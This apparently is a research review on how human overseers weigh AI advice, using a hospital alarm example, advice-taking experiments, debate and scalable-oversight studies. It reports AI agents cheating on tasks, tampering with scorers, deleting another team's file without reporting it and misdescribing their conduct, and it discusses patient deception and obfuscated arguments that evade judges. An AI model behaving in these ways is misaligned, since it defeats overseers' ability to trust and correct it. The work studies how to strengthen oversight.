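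Bergemann and colleagues also consider rewarding AI systems for accurate reports about each other. In theory, this could make a group of systems behave in any way the overseer wanted. The researchers treat this result as a benchmark rather than a practical scheme because it assumes that the systems hold different beliefs about one another and that the overseer can make rewards as large as needed.

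*Interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model, can provide further evidence. Suppose a detector that reads the system's internal activity flags 90% of its lies and 5% of its honest statements. If the managers think there is a 10% chance that tonight's alarm is a lie, that chance falls to 1.2% if the detector doesn't flag the alarm and rises to 67% if it does. Unlike a track record, this evidence concerns the alarm itself, so it could expose an enemy that had waited years to tell its first lie. But researchers have to develop the detector on lies they know about, often ones they have instructed a model to tell, and a lie that serves a model's own aims might look different inside.

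Bergemann and colleagues use "interpretability" more narrowly, to mean how precisely the overseer knows a system's bias. If the managers knew that their system always overstated the danger by 20 points, they could subtract 20. They could not correct a system that was unbiased on average but might be 20 points off in either direction. In their model, knowing the bias precisely is more valuable when the system is better aligned on average.

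### How likely is a current model to be dishonest?

Published tests show large differences between models. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. One of the tracker's benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work, meeting a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up storage space. It deleted a large file another team was using, then finished without filing a report.

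Among the 20 models tested, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

If these rates were the chance of a false alarm about the hospital's pipes, the cap on the likelihood ratio would limit the managers' credence to 56% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 20% for Claude Fable 5.2 and under 2% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. But a rate of cheating is only a rough guide to dishonest advice, because an agent can break a rule and openly admit it, or follow every rule and still give misleading advice. Gray Swan measures some related behaviour separately. Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0% for sycophancy (telling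 users what they want to hear) and 30.7% for dark patterns (manipulative ways of influencing them).

Some direct evidence suggests that cheating and dishonesty go together. The UK government's AI Security Institute looked for rule-breaking in its tests of cyber skills. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models broke the rules and that, when researchers asked them afterwards, they described their behaviour as wrong less than half the time. The institute treats its rule-breaking figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases. InternetUA also reports an August 2026 Anthropic study in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

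Measured rates also depend heavily on the task, the instructions and how carefully auditors look. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models at cybersecurity challenges. Without a warning, 37.1% of the successful attempts involved cheating. Two earlier audits had found cheating in only 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful attempts on a similar benchmark. Strict warnings reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% of all attempts, but four models cheated more after a warning. The hospital should therefore test its own system on its own kind of task, with the instructions it will use.

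A high rate of cheating is more informative than a low one. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the view that cheating when little is at stake is a warning about more important settings. That seems right, but good behaviour on minor tasks is much weaker evidence of good behaviour on major ones, because a hostile model that was willing to wait would behave well on minor tasks too. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% rate is a good reason to think it rarely cuts corners on ordinary work, but it is weak evidence of what the model would do if a single lie could achieve something it wanted.

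Current models' clumsy cheating is some evidence that they are not patiently deceiving their overseers. A model that was good at hiding its aims until a better opportunity would not break test rules in ways that automated monitors can detect. This argument is strongest for models that cheat often, and it weakens as developers train cheating out of their newest models.

The managers need separate estimates for everyday dishonesty and for patient deception. A few per cent is a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that one of the best current models will report dishonestly when it has nothing to gain. The estimate should be far higher for a model with a poor record or instructions that reward a particular answer, as the bluffing on 56% of hard tasks suggests. The managers can revise these figures with ordinary tests.

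No published rate measures the chance that a model is waiting for a more important decision, and ordinary tests can't lower that chance much. The managers could try several values and see whether their decision changes. If they think there is a 0.1% chance that a patient enemy would choose tonight to raise a false alarm about the pipes, their credence in contamination can reach 91%. If they put that chance at 5%, their credence can't exceed 17%.

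## Do human overseers give AI advice the right weight?

Managers who had good estimates of all these probabilities could still respond badly to an alarm, because people don't update as the formulas prescribe. Psychologists measure the response by the *weight on advice*, the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the adviser's that the person moves:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (adviser's estimate − first estimate)

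Suppose an engineer expects that disinfecting the hospital's pipes will take 10 days, the AI system estimates 30, and the engineer settles on 18. The engineer has moved 8 days across the 20-day gap between the two estimates, which gives the advice a weight of 0.4. The weight would be 0 if the engineer ignored the advice and 1 if the engineer adopted it.

People usually move less than halfway from their own estimate toward an adviser's. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* combines 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it fully, the average weight was 0.32 for advisers whose descriptions suggested low quality, 0.37 for neutral descriptions and 0.48 for descriptions that suggested high quality. AI advice seems to get a similar weight. In a forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal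 AI* (2026), 69 people gave an average weight of 0.38 to advice from a company's AI.

People's stated opinions of an adviser are a poor guide to how much weight they give its advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants rated AI advisers as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than human ones. But they gave about as much to charity after talking to an AI as after talking to a person or getting no advice.

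### What the right weight would be

For a numerical estimate, the right weight on the system's advice depends on the size of each party's errors. If the engineer's errors and the system's are independent and equally large on average, the best weight is 0.5. If the engineer's are typically twice as large, it is 0.8, because each party's weight should be proportional to the square of the other's typical error. If the errors also have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight is 1, because the engineer's estimate is then equivalent to the system's plus extra noise and contributes nothing.

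When people estimate a probability, the right weight also depends on their initial estimate. A report with a likelihood ratio of 19 should move a manager who starts at 50% to 95%, and one who starts at 1% to 16%. If the system stated 95%, the right weight would be 1 for the first manager and 0.16 for the second. Experimenters therefore need a benchmark, usually taken from Bayes' rule, to judge whether a weight is too high or too low.

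An overseer who knows an adviser's error rates can easily calculate how much weight its advice deserves. In the age-guessing experiment by Kovach and colleagues, the AI labelled about 83% of people over 21 and 30% of people under 21 "More likely Over 21", a likelihood ratio of 2.8. A participant who initially saw a 45% chance that someone was over 21 should have moved to about 69% after seeing that label. Participants who started between 40% and 50% moved by only about 8 points. But when participants started out nearly certain and the AI contradicted them, they moved further than they should have, so the same people gave the same AI too little weight in some cases and too much in others.

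Telling participants the error rates hardly changed how they updated. Across both groups, advice raised the share of correct judgements from 62% to 66%, although always copying the AI would have raised it to 76%.

The benchmark treats a participant's impression of a face and the AI's as independent, which may be wrong because both come from the same photograph. It also requires correct answers. Benk and Sokol (2026) object in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that many real decisions have no correct answer, because the goals and options are unclear. An experiment could test how well the hospital's managers use advice about whether the pipes contain bacteria, but it would be much harder to say what weight they should give a recommendation to close the unit.

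### Radiologists and double counting

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that accounts for shared evidence. They recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients, with or without an AI's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. They treated the average judgement of five specialists as the correct answer.

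Some radiologists read the same X-ray with and without the AI's prediction, either in sessions at least two weeks apart or one straight after the other. Agarwal and colleagues then used a statistical model to estimate how often a condition was present, given both the radiologist's unaided probability and the AI's. That estimate is what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the two together. To describe how real radiologists differed from it, they fitted the formula

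ln(final odds) = b × ln(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + d × ln(odds from own reading)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Bayes' rule sets both b and d to 1. In the version that fitted best, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight. Suppose a radiologist thinks a condition is 20% likely, and the AI's prediction is independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 16. Bayes' rule gives 80%, but a radiologist with these weights would reach only 38%.

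The best-fitting version also assumes that radiologists treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both come from the same X-ray. This may even lead them to adjust their estimates in the wrong direction. For example, a radiologist might notice a suspicious shadow and the AI might give a probability of 30%. Taken alone, 30% may be evidence for the disease because it is higher than the rate among all patients. But if the AI usually gives a much higher figure for X-rays with such a shadow, 30% is evidence against the disease. In the experiment, radiologists on average raised their probabilities when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, although under the benchmark they would have lowered them.

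Of these two errors, only double counting can make decisions worse than they would have been without the AI. Someone whose only error is giving the AI too little weight still moves in the right direction, so any decision they change is one they should have changed. Double counting helps to explain why access to the AI did not improve the radiologists' average accuracy, although the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of them. Its predictions helped when it was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when it was unsure.

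### When people accept wrong answers

Other experiments have found that people follow AI too readily. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven reasoning questions, each with an intuitive but wrong answer. In a well-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

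In the first of Shaw and Nave's three experiments, about two thirds of the 359 participants could consult a chatbot. Without telling them, the researchers had set it to give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong one to others. Those with access consulted it on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed its correct answers 93% of the time and its wrong ones 80% of the time. People without the chatbot answered 46% of the questions correctly. Those with it got 71% right when it was set to be accurate and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Access also raised their confidence by about 12 points, although roughly half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

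Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny. The term may be too harsh, since a participant who knew that chatbots usually get such puzzles right had good reason to trust this one and couldn't know that someone had tampered with it. But participants could have checked the answers with a little arithmetic, and many evidently didn't.

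Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, found that people gave AI advice too little weight. They analysed over 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people in ten datasets, which included medical diagnoses, fake videos and predictions of rearrest. The AI was right 77% of the time, but when it correctly contradicted people's first answers, they switched only 34% of the time.

| People and task | Accepted the AI's answer when it was right | Accepted it when it was wrong |
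|---|---|---|
| Reasoning questions, people who consulted the chatbot | 93% | 80% |
| Same questions, with pay and feedback for each answer | 92% | 58% |
| Ten datasets, people whose first answer differed from the AI's | 34% | 20% |

People's general willingness to accept advice varies far more across these experiments than their ability to tell good advice from bad. One likely reason is that Shaw and Nave's participants could ask the chatbot before committing to an answer, and probably did so when they were unsure, whereas the people in the third row had already formed an opinion.

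However, forming an opinion first does not always protect people from wrong advice. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants gave an answer first, but when they received no feedback, an assistant that was always wrong persuaded them about half the time. That assistant argued for its answers in conversation, while the AI in Berger and colleagues' main comparison gave only a choice or a probability.

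### Confident wording, explanations and visible errors

Confident wording probably increases the weight people give AI advice, but Shaw and Nave's experiments can't show by how much, because their chatbot presented its wrong answers confidently and they did not test a more hesitant version. Jones and colleagues provide better evidence that presentation matters. They found that conversations with an AI were substantially more persuasive than a bare statement of the answer it favoured, and that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. Arguing for the truth gave the AI an advantage only when participants were already very confident in their own answer. An overseer who finds an AI's argument persuasive has therefore learned little about whether it is correct.

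Explanations have not helped people spot bad advice as much as expected. In one of Berger and colleagues' datasets, adding explanations to an AI's skin cancer diagnoses did not make expert dermatologists more accurate. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested interfaces that broke an AI's advice down into its parts. These interfaces changed how often people followed correct advice but had no detectable effect on how often they caught the AI's mistakes. Participants overrode the advice in 30.5% of trials, and about two thirds of those overrides rejected a correct answer. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of quiz teams, suggests a reason. The features of an explanation that made teams trust it were not the ones that predicted whether the AI was correct.

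Seeing the AI make an error has a much clearer effect. Agarwal and colleagues cite 2015 research by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey that found people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, even when avoiding them is an error. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people tended to rely heavily on the AI at first, then trusted it less as they saw it make errors. When Shaw and Nave paid participants for correct answers and told them after each question whether they were right, the share of wrong advice they rejected rose from 20% to 42%. Because the payment and the feedback were introduced together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

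Without feedback, a person can judge an adviser only by how plausible its advice is, and many people don't do even that. In *Using Advice Without Considering Its Quality*, Bregolin, Hopfensitz and Panova asked 307 people to guess the colour of a ball from a jar of ten, of which six or seven were green and the rest blue. The computer program that advised them was equally likely to be perfect or defective, and a defective one was right only half the time. With seven green balls, a perfect adviser advises "blue" 30% of the time and a defective one 50%. Participants should therefore have lowered their estimate of the chance that the adviser was perfect from 50% to 38% after hearing "blue", and raised it to 58% after hearing "green".

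About half of the participants did not revise their view of the adviser's quality, though they did use its advice to guess the colour. Their demand for more advice did not depend on what the adviser had said, even though, with seven green balls, an adviser that had just said "blue" was no longer worth paying for. Bregolin and colleagues did not pay people for judging the adviser's quality accurately, so some may not have bothered to try.

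People in this experiment needed to revise their trust only slightly, so those who failed to do so lost little. The hospital could lose much more. After two unrelated and improbable alarms, managers who never revised their trust in the system would still give each alarm a 16% chance of being true, when the right figure is 1.4%.

### Warnings instead of recommendations

An AI can also warn people that a decision is important without recommending a choice. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues tested this with about 300 chess players, including 36 with master titles, from 55 countries. In some games, an AI showed players the best move at critical moments. In others, it only told them that the moment was critical, and in the rest it gave no help.

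Showing players the recommended move improved that move the most, but they then made more mistakes and took longer over the following moves. A warning improved both the immediate move and later ones. Players did better with either kind of help than with none. For experts, a warning gave over 70% of the benefit of an explicit recommendation, while weaker players benefited less from warnings.

A warning works if the person can find the answer once they know where to look. It might help the hospital's engineers if the system had noticed a faulty valve they could inspect. If the system has found a pattern that nobody else can see, a warning would only send them back to readings that look normal to them. They might then conclude that nothing is wrong, which would be a mistake if the system is much better than they are.

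### Why both underuse and overuse occur

An overseer can underuse AI advice by rejecting it when it is right, and also overuse it by accepting it when it is wrong. Reducing one error often increases the other. If the hospital told its engineers to be more sceptical, they would probably reject more false alarms but also more true ones. Overseers can reduce both errors only by getting better at telling right advice from wrong.

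Skill at a task does not guarantee that people will give AI advice the right weight. Among the quiz teams in *AI, Take the Wheel*, some strong teams relied on the AI too little, some weak teams relied on it too much, and moderately skilled teams struck the best balance. People also welcome advice that agrees with them. When one AI supported a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt correct advice 64.5% of the time.

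Many of these findings come from old AI systems. The radiologists used CheXpert, from 2019, the age-guessing AI was from 2018, and Shaw and Nave's chatbot ran on GPT-4o. The finding that a radiologist alone should decide some cases may not hold for a current system. Shaw and Nave planted their chatbot's errors, so the 80% measures how people respond to mistakes, not how often a current model would make them.

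The human tendencies may last longer, and underusing an AI's advice sacrifices more accuracy as the AI improves. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, errs independently of the AI, and accepts advice that contradicts their own answer at the rates Berger and colleagues found. With advice from an AI that is right 77% of the time, the person will be right 75% of the time. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the person will still be right only 79% of the time. People would probably defer more to an AI they knew was that accurate, but the meta-analysis suggests they might still defer far too little.

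Overuse of AI advice becomes rarer as AI improves, but people also get less practice at catching its errors. The few remaining errors may be on questions where the person has no opinion of their own to compare with the AI's advice.

### A fixed rule or case-by-case judgement?

If people can't reliably tell when to follow advice, they might do better with a rule set in advance. In the radiology experiment, a simple formula combined each radiologist's unaided probability with the AI's. It ranked a patient with a condition above one without it 88% of the time, compared with 85% for the AI alone. Radiologists who saw the AI's predictions and combined the two themselves did not improve on average. The 88% may be slightly too high because Agarwal and colleagues fitted the formula to the same cases they tested it on, but the two probabilities still contained information the radiologists could have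 used.

The researchers also used the AI's prediction for each case to work out who should decide it. This was usually the AI alone or a radiologist alone, and rarely a radiologist who had seen the prediction. For one common finding, if missing it was serious enough, radiologists should have read about half of the cases, mostly without the AI's help. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, and the physician Eric Topol have since argued for clearly separating the roles of AI and radiologists, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025).

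Berger and colleagues tested a rule in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. In all ten datasets, this rule was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by about 4.5 points overall. When the first person and the AI disagreed and the AI was right, the second person gave the same answer as the AI 71% of the time. People who were given the AI's advice accepted its corrections half as often.

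An even simpler rule, following the AI in every disagreement, might have done as well without a second person. The AI was right in about 62% of the disagreements. The tiebreakers were also right about 62% of the time, compared with 52% for people who received advice. The rule would have matched the tiebreakers only on average, because the AI was much weaker in some datasets than in others.

Fixed rules thus have the better record on questions with known answers, but these researchers could choose a rule because they had thousands of scored cases. A rule can fail when the AI lacks information that the person has. Radiologists became about 4% more accurate when they saw the clinical history, which the AI never received. And if a rule let the AI decide alone whenever it was confident, a misaligned AI could easily avoid scrutiny by expressing confidence.

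The hospital could still adopt a rule for combining opinions. Its engineers would write down their own credence before seeing an alarm. Someone would then update it with the likelihood ratio from the system's record on sensor readings like tonight's, so that nobody counted those readings twice. The engineers could depart from the result only by naming a fact the system lacked, such as that afternoon's disinfection, and the hospital would record whether those departures were right.

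## Can debate and similar methods make the recommendation partly checkable?

A rule for combining opinions helps the hospital's managers use an alarm, but it doesn't let them examine the reasons for it. They could ask the system to explain itself, an arrangement researchers call *consultancy*. One AI argues for an answer, and a weaker judge, who may question it, decides whether to accept it. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) points out that most people who review an AI's answer are in the judge's position. Everything they hear comes from one side, and a consultant arguing for a wrong answer has no reason to mention the evidence against it.

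In *debate*, a second AI argues against the first. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a form of *scalable oversight*, the search for methods that let a weaker judge supervise a stronger AI. Each debater earns its reward by winning, so the opponent gains by finding a flaw, and the judge can focus on the disputed step. The hospital's alarm might rest on hundreds of readings. If the opponent objects that a contractor disturbed the sensors by flushing the pipes that afternoon, the managers can start with the maintenance log. The proposal assumes that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one.

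### A debate about a computer program

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reproduces a debate that went as intended. The task, from a programming contest, was to write a program that arranges a given number of points in a tree, where every point except the root hangs from another point. The size of a point's subtree is the number of points below it, plus one for the point itself. The sizes of all the subtrees had to add up to a requested total.

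One AI wrote a program and defended it. The program rejected a request as impossible only if the total was smaller than the number of points. When the judge, a smaller model, saw the program without any criticism, it worked through the examples in the problem statement and one trivial case, found no errors and accepted it, but the program failed six of the ten hidden tests.

In the debate, a critic objected that the program's limit was too low. With three points, the smallest possible total is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, when two of the points hang directly from the root. Totals of 3 and 4 are therefore impossible, but the program would still try to build a tree for them. The judge worked out the limit for itself, made up a three-point example that neither debater had used, and rejected the program after finding that it returned a tree with the wrong total. The judge could check the objection with a little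 arithmetic, without solving the contest problem or trusting the critic.

In another debate in the same study, the critic correctly warned that a program would fail when its input was zero. The judge, a different model, replied with a table that wrongly showed the program had a special rule for zero, and accepted the faulty program with 99% confidence. As *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) puts it, exposing a flaw is useful only if the judge recognises it.

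### Early experiments with assigned answers

Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a baseline in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Their debaters could read a text that the judge could not, and judges were more accurate after debates than after consultancies. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger language models also helped weaker judges in this setting, and that judges did better when the debaters were trained or selected to be more persuasive. Kenton and colleagues then tried tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters, and found that debate no longer consistently beat asking the judge for an answer without one. Some of the earlier gains probably came from debaters quoting passages the judge could not read.

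These experiments also made consultancy look worse than it would be in ordinary use. As Zhang and colleagues note, the researchers assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. A judge who believed every consultant would be right only 50% of the time. If the consultant chose its own answer and was right 80% of the time, the same judge would be right 80% of the time.

The likelihood ratio avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how many of the answers are false. But the ratio may differ between assigned answers and chosen ones. A consultant assigned a false answer may know it is false and hide the evidence against it, while one that chose a false answer by mistake may present all the evidence and still convince the judge.

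### Human judges and AI judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people chose between two statements on an unfamiliar scientific or technical subject. In one pair, about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that it paid for research into them and concluded that they were not viable. After their first choice, people read a debate or questioned a consultant, then chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant, and the researchers assigned its positions.

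Among the 92 people who answered the same question before and after reading a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. About 21% of them switched from the wrong statement to the right one, and 4% switched the other way. The 80 people in the consultancy group questioned a consultant instead. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a scale of 100.

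Accuracy improved after debate, which is encouraging, but only to 57.6%. With 92 people, the 95% confidence interval is about 47% to 67%, which includes the accuracy expected from guessing. The debate group also began with more wrong answers than the consultancy group, so it had more to correct. The 9-point difference between the groups' final scores could be due to chance, but chance is less likely to explain the difference between their gains.

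Judges were more accurate when their votes were combined. Carro and colleagues grouped people who had read the same debate into threes and weighted their votes by confidence. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion did not improve accuracy in a separate experiment, where people were right 63% of the time after a debate and 62% after discussing the question with each other. More confident judgements after a debate were also more likely to be right. Accuracy rose from 61% to 74% when the researchers kept only judgements with a confidence of at least 75.

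The AI judges gave mixed results:

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72% | 48% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. Most of the models had probably seen the relevant facts in training, so a debate could add little and might persuade them to abandon a correct answer. The researchers also instructed some models to start from a true or false belief about the general subject. Debate then significantly helped Gemini 2.5 Pro (from 50% to 60%) and GPT-4o (from 54% to 61%), but it had almost no effect on GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4. The instructions may have confounded these results, since a model that sticks to a false belief may be doing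 so because it was instructed to hold it.

### When the adviser chooses its own answer

Elasky and colleagues tested debate with an AI that chose its own answer, as a hospital's system would choose its own recommendation. A critic, another copy of the same model, could agree or disagree with the answer, and the judge saw the whole problem. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with answers that a computer could mark.

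Elasky and colleagues were interested in training. Developers often have one model mark another's answers and reward those it marks as right, so a judge that accepts wrong answers trains the other model to produce more of them. The researchers scored judges by how well they identified both right and wrong answers, so a judge that accepted everything would do badly. Compared with consultancy, debate improved the score by 14 to 16 points (out of 100) in three of five pairings of models and showed no benefit in the other two. In one of the three, the gain fell from 14 points to 7 when the judge received simpler instructions.

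Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In both unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and its presence seemed to make the judge do less of its own checking. Among the correct verdicts reviewed, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 67% to 82% without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. This explanation is reasonable, but with only five pairings it remains a hypothesis.

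Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Removing the later rebuttals made no measurable difference, and for one pairing it cut the cost per puzzle from $0.49 to $0.13. Adding a second consultant, which defended its own answer, did not help. An overseer with a limited budget should therefore pay for one independent criticism before paying for a longer argument.

The study did not train any models on the judges' verdicts. Carro and colleagues cite two 2026 experiments that trained models with debate. In one, debate reduced *reward hacking*, where a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. In the other, accuracy on math problems improved, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

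### From a verdict to a likelihood ratio

To use a judge's verdict as evidence, an overseer needs the two rates at which the judge accepts answers:

likelihood ratio of an acceptance = P(judge accepts | answer is right) / P(judge accepts | answer is wrong)

In one pairing, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 120 logic puzzles, 75 of them correctly, and the weaker Gemini 3 Flash judged its answers. After consultancy, the judge accepted 74 of the 75 right answers (98.7%) and 22 of the 45 wrong ones (48.9%), a likelihood ratio of 2.0. After debate, it accepted all 75 right answers and 10 of the wrong ones (22.2%), a ratio of 4.5. The answers it accepted were right 77% of the time after consultancy and 88% after debate, compared with 62.5% for all of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers.

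The same calculation for all five pairings gives:

| Adviser and judge | Wrong answers accepted, consultancy | Wrong answers accepted, debate | Likelihood ratio, consultancy | Likelihood ratio, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 49% | 22% | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 70% | 47% | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 61% | 33% | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 42% | 42% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
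| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 38% | 43% | 2.2 | 2.1 |

These rates describe answers that the adviser had already proposed. The managers should therefore apply the ratio to the credence they hold after hearing the alarm, or they would leave out the evidence from the alarm. In the trial of the hospital's system, a stated 95% raised their credence from 1% to 8.6%. If their judge were as good as Gemini 3 Flash, an acceptance would raise it to 16% after consultancy or 30% after debate. The 30% figure is rough because it is based on only 45 wrong answers. The true rate of wrongly accepting such answers could be anywhere from about 12% to 36%, which puts the managers' credence between 21% and 43%. They would also need to measure the rates on questions about pipes, since a judge of logic puzzles may be better or worse at judging those.

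A rejection after debate would be a strong reason to doubt the alarm, because Gemini 3 Flash rejected 35 of the 45 wrong answers after debate and none of the 75 right ones. It would not be conclusive, because 75 is too small a sample to rule out a 4% chance of rejecting a right answer.

Hearing an adviser defend its answer can make a judge's acceptance less informative even as the judge's overall accuracy improves. When Opus 4.5 saw only the proposed answer, it accepted 65% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, a ratio of 1.6. When it also saw the adviser's arguments, it accepted 96% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones, a ratio of 1.4, so the arguments mostly made it more willing to accept answers, whether right or wrong.

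For a debate between two assigned answers, the ratio is simply the judge's accuracy divided by the error rate, provided the judge is equally accurate whichever side is right. The people in Carro and colleagues' experiment were 57.6% accurate, which gives a ratio of about 1.4, and the groups of three had a ratio of 1.9. Either verdict would give the managers stronger evidence than an average insider's share purchase, but far too little to make them confident about an improbable claim.

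### When the adviser is much stronger than the judge

Debate seems to work best when the judge is weaker than the critic but still able to check its objections. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen judge with a model as strong as the debaters, debate's advantage over consultancy shrank from 14 points to 3, because the new judge could find more of the errors on its own. A very weak judge, however, can't follow the objections. The hospital's managers need to worry about being that weak a judge, and more so as their system improves.

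Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how success depends on the gap in ability. They rated models on the Elo scale used in chess, with ratings from a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. With a gap of 400 points, the stronger model should win about ten votes in eleven. Models of different strengths then acted as debaters and judges on four sets of questions. On three of the sets, stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters were no better at misleading them. Each debater faced an opponent of its own strength, which makes the result for debaters less surprising.

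From these results, Engels and colleagues estimated how well debate would work if a trusted model oversaw a stronger one, directly or through a chain of intermediate models. The estimated success rate falls as the gap between the two models grows. At a gap of 400 points, it is 51.7%, compared with 9.4% to 13.5% in the three other oversight games they studied. But a judge could win half the debates by tossing a coin, whereas random play would almost never win the other games. A success rate of 51.7% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of only 1.07.

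The estimate is also an extrapolation, because the strongest and weakest models in the study were less than 300 points apart. The researchers used only 20 questions from each set, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. So 51.7% is a poor forecast for any particular pair of current models, but it is a reason not to assume that a method that works across a small gap will work across a large one.

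One way to ask less of the judge is to have the advisers work through their disagreement together. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two AIs that disagree look for the *crux*, the premise or step that causes their disagreement, and either may change its position. On expert-level questions, judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with standard debate. However, the method assumes that both advisers are honest. When the two AIs agree, the judge nearly always accepts their answer, so the outcome depends mainly on the advisers. The method could help managers who worry about mistakes, but it offers no protection if both AIs are trying to get the unit closed.

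### What the proofs guarantee

Computer scientists have proved that, under certain conditions, a weak judge can reach the right verdict even if one debater does everything it can to deceive. *Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error* (2026) shows that this is possible for every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve in a reasonable time (polynomial time). The judge can be a machine with a fixed amount of memory that uses a fixed number of coin tosses, and its chance of error can be made as small as one likes.

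The basic technique is *cross-examination*. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), a debater called Alice sets out a computation step by step, her opponent Bob points to a step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) analyses a version for computations that involve chance, in which Alice states a probability for each next step and Bob can halt the debate at any probability he disputes.

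The original 2018 guarantee relied on debaters with unlimited computing power, an assumption that *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) calls too strong. In practice, Bob's computing power is limited, so he may know that Alice's argument is wrong but be unable to find the error. Alice can exploit this with an *obfuscated argument*, a long chain of plausible steps with a flaw hidden among them.

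Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, deal with this by making Alice avoid fragile arguments. Suppose everyone agrees that a claim is true if most of the relevant papers are correct and support it. Alice says that two thirds of them do. If her claim is false, no more than half really do, so at least a sixth of all the papers are ones she has misdescribed. Bob picks a paper at random from those she counted in her favour. His chance of hitting a misdescribed one is at least

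(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4

Sixteen independent picks would catch Alice 99% of the time, no matter how many papers there are. But if Alice says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single error could reverse the result, and Bob would have to check all 50. Under Li and colleagues' rules, Alice loses if Bob instead shows that the argument is too sensitive to small errors.

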